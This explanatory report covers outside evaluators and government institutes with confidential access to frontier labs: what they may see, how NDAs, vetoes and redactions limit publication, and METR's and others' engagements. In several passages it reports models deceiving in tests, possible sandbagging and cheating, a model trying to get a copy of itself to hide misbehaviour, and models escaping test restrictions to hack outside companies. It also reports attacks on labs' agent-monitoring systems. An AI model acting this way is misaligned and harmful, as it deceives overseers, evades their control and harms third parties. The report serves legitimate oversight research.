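# Evaluators and government AI institutes with confidential access to frontier labs: what they learn and what they may publish

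## Who stands between the labs and the public

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The public sees their finished models and whatever documents the companies choose to publish. A few outside organisations see more. They test unreleased models or read a lab's internal safety evidence, and in return they agree to keep part of what they learn secret. Some are nonprofits, some are businesses, and two are government institutes, one British and one American.

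### What the labs hold back

A lab's most obvious secret is its unreleased model, which staff may use inside the company well before customers do. Labs also keep back training details (such as how much computing power went into a model), records of incidents in which a model did something nobody had authorised, and internal safety results, including poor ones.

Labs publish some of this information themselves, in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report gives the lab's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. In October 2025, Anthropic published an early risk report on the danger that its model Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own accord (Anthropic, 2025). The company blacked out some of the text and attached a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

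Anthropic gives two reasons for secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but a company could have others. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that developers may also worry about outsiders uncovering improprieties that bring legal trouble or bad press. It is hard to tell from outside which reason applies in a given case.

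People outside a lab have reason to want information about its unreleased models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that while a model is still internal, people inside the lab can misuse it, and it can act against its developers' wishes. Tests timed to the release date come too late to address these risks. Such harm occurred in 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no say in how OpenAI contained the models.

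Business customers have a more common problem, which is testing a model for their particular use. A firm that uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know how it behaves in that setting, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such firms rarely have the developer information they would need to test it.

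METR itself accepted, in the same January 2025 post, that transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security, so publishing everything is not an obvious remedy. Labs and governments settled on a middle course. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They said they should still share what they could not publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*).

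### Three conditions

Trusted actors stand between the labs and the public. The term is unofficial, and here it means organizations that see non-public information from a lab, may not freely share it, and are not run by that lab. This excludes researchers who study a model through an ordinary paid account, because they see no non-public information, and a lab's own safety team, because the lab runs it.

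For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR examined internal evidence on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings relied on the removed material.

The restriction is usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information. It affects evaluators' daily work as well as their published reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few people inside the organisation may see. An unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can read its outputs. The policy warns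 staff about confirming that METR lacks access to something, because people can use such denials to work out what it does have access to. It also warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

Under METR's rules, staff may comment on labs outside official communications using only public information, and they should avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this". So neither their offhand opinions about the state of AI nor their silence should hint at what METR has seen.

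A body can meet the three conditions without being good at its job or financially independent of the lab. Making independence part of the definition would prejudge one of the main disputes about these organisations.

### The main organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known work measures what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

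Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests for scheming, meaning that a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with engineered pandemics, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It does some of this testing on versions of a model without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses every dangerous question. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

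The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also began as an AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both test models before release under agreements with the labs.

Some of these bodies fund or work for one another. The British institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR provides paid technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

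### The pilots of 2023

The arrangement began small in early 2023, when OpenAI let ARC Evals (now METR), a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), test GPT-4 before its release. This kind of testing is called pre-deployment evaluation. The team wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, which roughly means copying itself to new machines and getting the money or computing power to keep running.

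The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the terms of ARC's access. ARC received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further on the task in question, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also did not see the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. In preliminary experiments, ARC found the versions it had ineffective at the task. This finding did not cover the released model, and OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to run further experiments on the final version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

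A similar exercise with Anthropic's Claude was just as informal. On its home page at the time, ARC Evals announced partnerships with both companies and raised the possibility of one day certifying labs that met safety standards. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took the name METR that December.

METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct many people's impression that someone independent was checking frontier models. It asked readers not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations". METR had worked under NDA, with neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. No one formally expected its results to affect release decisions, and it lacked the access needed for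 a proper evaluation.

Organisations rarely play down their own importance like this, so the statement deserves weight. If ARC's testers had found something alarming in GPT-4, they could have told OpenAI, but OpenAI would have decided whether the public heard about it.

The pilots did not become routine straight away. A 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British institute, but only with safety training in place, and it did not let them fine-tune the models. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, for METR's *Frontier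 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Auditors, regulators and whistleblowers

METR had a substantive reason to object to the word "audit." An auditor in the full sense has a duty to examine something against a standard and deliver a verdict, even an unwelcome one. Until recently, no American law created that duty for frontier AI. Illinois created one with SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to retain an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer.

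The Illinois statute requires an audit of the developer's compliance with the law itself, which is a narrower question than whether the models are safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader audit that would cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes its safety decisions. California's SB 813 goes less far than the Illinois law, because it lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one.

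An auditor might well see confidential material and sign an NDA, so the same organisation could be both an auditor under Illinois law and a member of the intermediate tier. As an auditor, it would gain the duty. Without such a duty, as Kalkar and colleagues put it, independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

The law lets a regulator demand information and punish a refusal, much as a bank examiner can insist on seeing a bank's books. The British and American institutes are part of government but are not regulators, and they have tested models by agreement with the labs. That could change in the United States, where a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have CAISI license the organisations that verify frontier models.

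A whistleblower may know as much as any evaluator, and usually knows more. Unlike evaluators, who publish what their agreements allow, whistleblowers disclose what the company wanted to keep confidential. In a January 2025 post, METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections at the labs, so it evidently did not think outside evaluation made them unnecessary.

### Cases at the edge

An academic meets all three conditions if they have signed an NDA and a lab gives them early access to an unreleased model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. They may meet them for only a few weeks, until the model comes out and the embargo ends. Such an academic is a marginal member of the group, but most professional evaluation has not gone much deeper. Charnock and colleagues find that third-party evaluators have typically tested versions of a model through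 an API, without seeing the systems the lab runs around it.

Paid red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, are harder to place. Someone whom the lab hires by the hour to attack what it chooses and hand over the results is in effect temporary staff, and falls outside the tier. A firm that uses its own methods and signs its own conclusions falls inside, even if the lab pays it. Many real arrangements lie between the two. Raji and colleagues found in 2022, in work that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on, that many supposedly external audits were hybrids in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. ARC's work on GPT-4 was part of what OpenAI called its expert red-teaming efforts. It probably still belongs in the tier, because ARC had its own staff and reached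 its own findings, but ARC had no independent say over what happened to those findings.

A lab employee who leaves to join an evaluator brings knowledge of the lab and, usually, a continuing obligation to keep it confidential. The evaluator gains no right to publish that knowledge, so the hire alone does not put the organisation in the tier. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the labs' own staff. For example, METR's co-founder Beth Barnes previously worked at OpenAI. Filan (2024) interviewed her about METR's relationship with the labs in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

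The consultancy Accenture fits the definition least well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for people from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company admitted pooled or government money would be better.

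The two firms already had close business ties. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the consultancy's staff on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the product it will evaluate. Still, Anthropic does not run Accenture, and Accenture will see what the public cannot. How freely it may report is less clear, since Anthropic concedes that no reporting standards yet exist for such evaluators. The business ties may raise doubts about Accenture's independence, but its position between the lab and the public places it in the tier on any likely reporting terms.

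In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team equipment and desks in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR employs the team, runs the evaluation and will publish the results. The arrangement affects how much the evaluators can see. Anthropic has the ambitious goal of closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a lab's systems and what the lab itself understands.

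## What evaluators are allowed to see

An evaluator can test a lab's newest model before the public gets it and still learn little about it, as happened to ARC with GPT-4. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get. It has no category for the staff evaluators may question or the computing power they may use, though both matter a good deal in practice.

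### The model

Paying customers get the finished model with its safeguards on, so a refusal may hide the model's ability to answer. Some evaluators instead get a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. The lab can also switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a deception test of ordinary GPT-5 and a helpful-only version. The testers gave each model a goal, then recorded whether it reported a false value and whether it stuck to the lie in an audit. Ordinary GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version in 93%. When the testers emphasized the goal more strongly, the rates rose to 21% and 99%. A customer, without access to the helpful-only version, could have seen only the lower rate in each case. But the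 gap doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company makes helpful-only models with additional training, and that training might itself make a model more likely to deceive.

Recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Labs often hide the raw text from customers. Evaluators want it because a model may sandbag, or underperform on purpose when it detects a test, and they can't tell from the answer alone. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* credits this review with helping to show that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

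Evaluators can measure rare behaviour better if they also have access to log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can write out the dangerous answer and add up the log-probabilities of its words to calculate how likely the whole answer is, without waiting for it to appear. This method works only for answers that somebody has thought to write down.

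An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model can test what it could do if someone trained it for a harmful task. This matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, or when the lab plans to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In either case, a user could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The deepest access lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings. They can record activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer, and look for patterns associated with lying or sandbagging. They also have a better chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed model.

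### Documents, people, time and computing power

Evaluators can't learn what a lab's own staff have already found by prompting the model, so they depend on what the lab shares. The lab could say only whether an evaluator's findings match its own, describe its test methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Evaluators can check whether the lab tested competently if they have the transcripts, but they have to trust that it did if they get only a yes or no.

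Incident records show what a model did during real work inside the company, which an artificial test may not reproduce. In June 2026, OpenAI shared such records for the evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that they included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Logs can also be unreliable. METR later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

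A lab's staff can fill in what its documents leave out. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR read existing internal materials, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. For a review of the next report, in early 2026, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Interviews have an advantage over written answers because the interviewer can immediately follow up on a vague reply.

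Short deadlines limit what evaluators can do with this access. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run their existing tests and catch obvious problems, but Charnock and colleagues find that this is too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Outside evaluators can lack the computing power to run a test at all. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights are public, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them in order to estimate the most harm a malicious user might do. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major labs could repeat the experiment, so it asked outsiders, including METR, to review its methods and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response, but nobody outside the company repeated the measurement.

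### Three access levels and the EU Code

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will meet their duties under EU law. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) and match each to a standard that the Code mentions.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the lab tells them | Time | Standard in the Code |
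|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to the model, to earlier versions and to a helpful-only version; read raw reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | Topics included in and excluded from training; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days | Best practice |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and classifier responses | All of AL1, plus tool and run-time settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 working days | State of the art |
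| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full access to internal workings and to the classifiers themselves | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access | More than 20 working days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result.

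The match to the Code is the authors' interpretation. Under the Code, for example, evaluators who monitor a model after its release need the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought. The authors infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are probably similar. This inference is reasonable, but a lab's lawyers could read the Code differently. The authors also warn that a company could follow best practice, or even the state of the art, and still fall short of the Code.

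AL1 is also more demanding than its description as black-box access with "minimal information" suggests. It includes the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which counts as substantial disclosure on the paper's own scale. It also includes 20 working days, the period that is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so even the lowest level required more than some labs were giving. The paper describes AL2 as clearly within the companies' reach.

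### Did the lab train the model on its safety tests?

To compare the levels, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a lab trained a model on the same tests it later used to show the model was safe. If it did, good results may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A lab can train on its tests by accident, because many tests are on the public web, where labs collect much of their training text.

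To check whether a model was trained on a published test, a customer can type in the first half of a question and see whether the model completes it word for word. If it doesn't, that proves little, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Public documents don't settle the question either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists public internet data, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic gave more detail about Claude 4. Its account, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, gives March 2025 as the cut-off for web text and explains which pages the company's web crawler avoids. A published safety test could still be in either company's training data.

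At AL1, the evaluator can compare versions of the model saved at different points in training. If the score jumps between two versions on the lab's test but stays flat on a new test of equal difficulty, the model may have been trained on the lab's test between those points. The model's raw reasoning might also show it recognising a question, and the lab would say which subjects its fine-tuning covered. This evidence can justify suspicion, but the evaluator would still need an admission from the lab to be sure.

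With the log-probabilities available at AL2, an evaluator can make a sharper comparison, between the probability the model assigns to a question's original wording and the probability it assigns to a paraphrase. If the original scores far higher, that text was probably in the training data. It could have come from a test file or from a blog post that quoted the test, and AL2 adds no information about the training data that would let the evaluator distinguish the two.

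AL3 is the only level at which the evaluator could search the data directly, through a controlled query system, and read how staff selected and filtered it. Finding the test would settle the question, but a search that found nothing would be good evidence only if the lab had opened all its data, including text written by other models, which might contain reworded test questions. Evaluators have good reason to want access to people as well as files, because an engineer who had assembled the data could say what the search had missed.

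Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by writing their own tests and keeping them secret. But to run the tests, they normally have to send the questions to the lab's computers. OpenAI offers zero data retention where an evaluator needs it, so it doesn't keep what the evaluator sends.

### From early versions to company laptops

Access remained limited after the 2023 pilots. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between those pilots and the evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024. Joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic then became frequent.

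In August 2025, OpenAI also gave METR written answers to what METR called an assurance checklist for GPT-5. METR used the checklist to rule out ways its results might mislead. For instance, reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the lab hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent, and an evaluator can't establish this from transcripts. METR said the answers made it more confident in its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

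Outsiders can't easily judge how reliable those answers were. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the public report left out some details of the checklist and its specific language. An assurance also depends on the lab's honesty and on whether the person answering knows the truth. It is still better than silence, because a false written answer is a specific lie that a former employee could later expose.

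In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. These included models the companies were using themselves, whether or not a release was near. That June, OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, along with raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the earlier exercise.

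That access was generous by earlier standards, but it wasn't enough to determine why later models might misbehave less often. They may have become safer, or they may have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR got some of that access in 2026. In March, it announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, it announced a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also included someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

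Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need employee-level access. Testing the final model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its Hugging Face example is still hard to rebut.

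The METR team in Anthropic's offices has company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, meaning the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

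Encouraging employees to talk may matter more than providing laptops, because an evaluator who works in the building may hear about a problem that nobody had thought to include in a questionnaire. But employees can still choose to say nothing. Employee-like access is also not necessarily AL3, since a risk analyst at a lab may have no right to search the training data, and a visitor with the same permissions could not search it either. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

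### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's stated default gives evaluators much less access than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI said in November 2025 that evaluators normally get models that are ready, or intended, for public use, and get helpful-only versions or non-public information when the evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, testers of cybersecurity and biological risks had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations read the model's raw reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR much more access than its default, for the on-site investigation and the attack on its monitoring system.

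Google and Meta have a shorter public record. METR had access to their best internal models for about a month through the spring exercise. But METR lists a dozen evaluations of individual models done in partnership with a developer, and all of them were of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

### Why the labs hold back

Deeper access gives outsiders more to leak. Evaluators who fine-tune a model and study its filters learn how to get around those filters. A skilled analyst can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and someone with access to its internal workings might recover weights. Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, logging what they open, or having them work on site. Other industries already use such controls with their auditors.

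Evaluators have also tried to show that they can be trusted with secrets. Besides using codenames, METR (2026) makes a copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Staff may log in to most services only from approved devices, and METR tests its security at least once a year. Recruits practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations.

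A month after METR described these measures, an attacker stole one of its API keys. METR (2026) explained the theft in August. A researcher with no access to sensitive material had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an app built with AI help had silently disabled the login. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely involve heavy usage, the credits were free, and the key had no spending limit.

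The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing the labs' confidential information. METR accidentally left a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public website. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but some output from restricted models had got into it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Meanwhile, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models were probing METR's systems and had tried the same entry point. METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

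The labs' worry has some basis, since an evaluator's mistake made confidential output accessible to strangers. But the episode is a better argument against sending sensitive data to evaluators' own systems than against letting evaluators see it, because staff who work on a lab's laptops, inside its network, have less reason to keep copies elsewhere.

A newer danger is that the model itself may do harm during an outside test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet while working in or with a third party's test environment, and broke into the systems of three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026), which was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security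 efforts* reports that testers at the British institute deliberately gave internet access to a Claude model without cyber safeguards, which then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Evaluators need versions without safeguards to measure what a model can do, and those versions are the most dangerous to lose control of. But keeping evaluators out would not remove the danger, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing.

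Access also takes up staff time for setting up controls, answering questions and supervising visitors, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and one employee to coordinate each evaluation. They also argue that, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burden. This argument is weak, because a company that volunteers for a week of testing through an API has shown only that it thinks a week of testing is worth the trouble.

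Competition is the hardest of the labs' reasons to answer. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November 2026 report on its research speed, it told METR that it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had already seen that evidence and also works with Anthropic's rivals. Its staff could unintentionally reveal what they know by asking one lab a question they learned to ask at another. NDAs and strict separation between projects reduce this risk. Assigning each evaluator permanently to one lab would reduce it further, but would make it harder for evaluators to compare labs' practices.

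## What evaluators may publish

Evaluators usually agree to publication terms before they see a lab's private evidence. The terms determine how much of that evidence reaches readers, and vary so much that two evaluators with identical access could produce very different reports.

### Vetoes, redactions and the right to mention them

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator attacks the system a lab uses to monitor its AI agents, and the system misses nine of twelve attempts at sabotage. The evaluator would have to describe how the system works to explain why it missed them.

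Under total secrecy, only the lab learns the result, and the evaluator may not even confirm that the test took place. Under a publication veto, which is slightly looser, the evaluator may write a public report, but the lab can block it.

With an open-ended redaction right, the lab can remove any non-public information from the report but can't block its publication. It could remove both the description of the monitoring system and the figure of nine in twelve, since neither is public. The evaluator might be left with only a sentence about having concerns, so a lab that used the right to the full could achieve almost the same effect as a veto.

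The lab and the evaluator can instead agree in advance which categories of information the lab may remove. If "security details" is a category, the lab can cut the description but should have to leave the figure in. The lab might object that attackers could learn from the figure that the system is weak, so the two sides could still disagree after fixing the categories.

The evaluator may also have the right to say that the lab removed something and whether the evaluator's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR calls such a note a redaction summary statement. A stronger right lets the evaluator say whether the removal was justified. Readers can't judge a deletion they haven't seen, and the evaluator may be the only outsider who has read both versions.

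Contracts can combine these terms in almost any way. For example, a lab could hold a veto while the evaluator kept the right to announce that the lab had used it. The lab would then probably be more careful about using the veto.

### METR's terms since 2023

METR's terms are the easiest to follow because it often states them at the top of a report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The table compares METR's main engagements and the terms Anthropic announced for the METR team in its offices.

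| Engagement | The lab's power over the text | What METR could say about removals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Complete, since METR had no right to report its findings | Nothing | OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in its own report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review and approval before publication | What kinds of passage came out, and that its conclusions stayed the same | OpenAI's review took out details and wording of the assurance checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report |
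| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No approval right, but each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently | METR noted the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | Some supporting detail came out without a note |
| Anthropic's terms for the METR team in its offices, 15 October 2026 | No veto; redaction only in narrow categories fixed in advance | That Anthropic removed something, and whether METR thinks the removal justified | The terms cover METR's own assessments of Anthropic |
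| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Veto, and redaction of any part | Whether Anthropic had removed anything | Anthropic removed nothing; METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

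Total secrecy is hard to document because an engagement that appears in a public source is no longer completely secret. The 2023 pilots came close, since everyone involved acknowledged the tests but *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes the labs as having full control of the findings.

By August 2025, METR could publish its own long report on GPT-5, subject to OpenAI's review. METR's Sato, who listed the three kinds of missing passage, said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

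The cuts made METR's conclusions harder to test, even if they didn't change them. METR's confidence in its results rested partly on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's checklist answers, and outsiders could have checked both more closely with longer extracts and the exact wording.

Jurkovic and colleagues fared better a year later, under terms that were at least as strict on paper. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This doesn't prove that the veto was harmless, because the only reviews published under a veto are those the lab allowed. If Anthropic had blocked an earlier review, there would be no published document saying so.

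### OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. The agreements let evaluators use their own work for non-commercial research and teaching, provided that they reveal no confidential information without written permission and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpts require its approval without listing grounds for refusal, which in effect gives the company a veto.

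The definition of confidential information is also broad. It includes OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models write, and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released that exact version by the planned publication date. So even after OpenAI releases a finished model, evaluators aren't free to discuss its earlier snapshots or a helpful-only version that customers never get. Evaluators often learn the most from those versions. OpenAI can make exceptions and evidently does, because Apollo Research has published deception rates for a helpful-only GPT-5.

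A clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it couldn't tell readers that OpenAI had a right of approval unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI made it possible to discuss the terms by publishing the excerpts.

Under one excerpted agreement, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI development; OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than one. It's unclear which evaluators benefit from this limit, since the excerpts name the parties differently and seem to come from more than one standard agreement.

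The same excerpt lets evaluators disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. None of the published excerpts makes an exception for evaluators who find a serious danger and want to warn the public.

OpenAI reviewed both Apollo Research's report on its o1 model and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 before they were published. SecureBio's publication terms are less clear. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology test to assess GPT-5, and Anthropic named SecureBio as an evaluator in October 2026, but the terms the press reported at the time were for METR, and SecureBio's may be quite different.

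### The silent exit

With the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tried to publish without asking for approval. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but no company could block the text.

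This weakens the case for approval rights as a safeguard against mistakes. Evaluators do make mistakes, and the lab's staff are well placed to catch them, but they can do so by reading a draft and replying.

The companies could also keep findings from the public by leaving the exercise, which any of them could do without public notice before approving the use of its information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could in principle have read METR's assessment, disliked it and dropped out. If a fifth company had done this, the public report would have covered only the remaining companies, and METR could not have told readers about the withdrawal.

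METR itself disclosed the option to leave and explained that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability". It had offered the option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. That may have been a sensible concession to get four competitors to join a process that had no template, but it means readers can't tell from the list of participants which companies declined to be assessed and which left halfway.

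METR also decided which redactions to mention, flagging only those that removed information it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment that any unmarked removals were not highly relevant.

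### Anthropic's October terms and the November report

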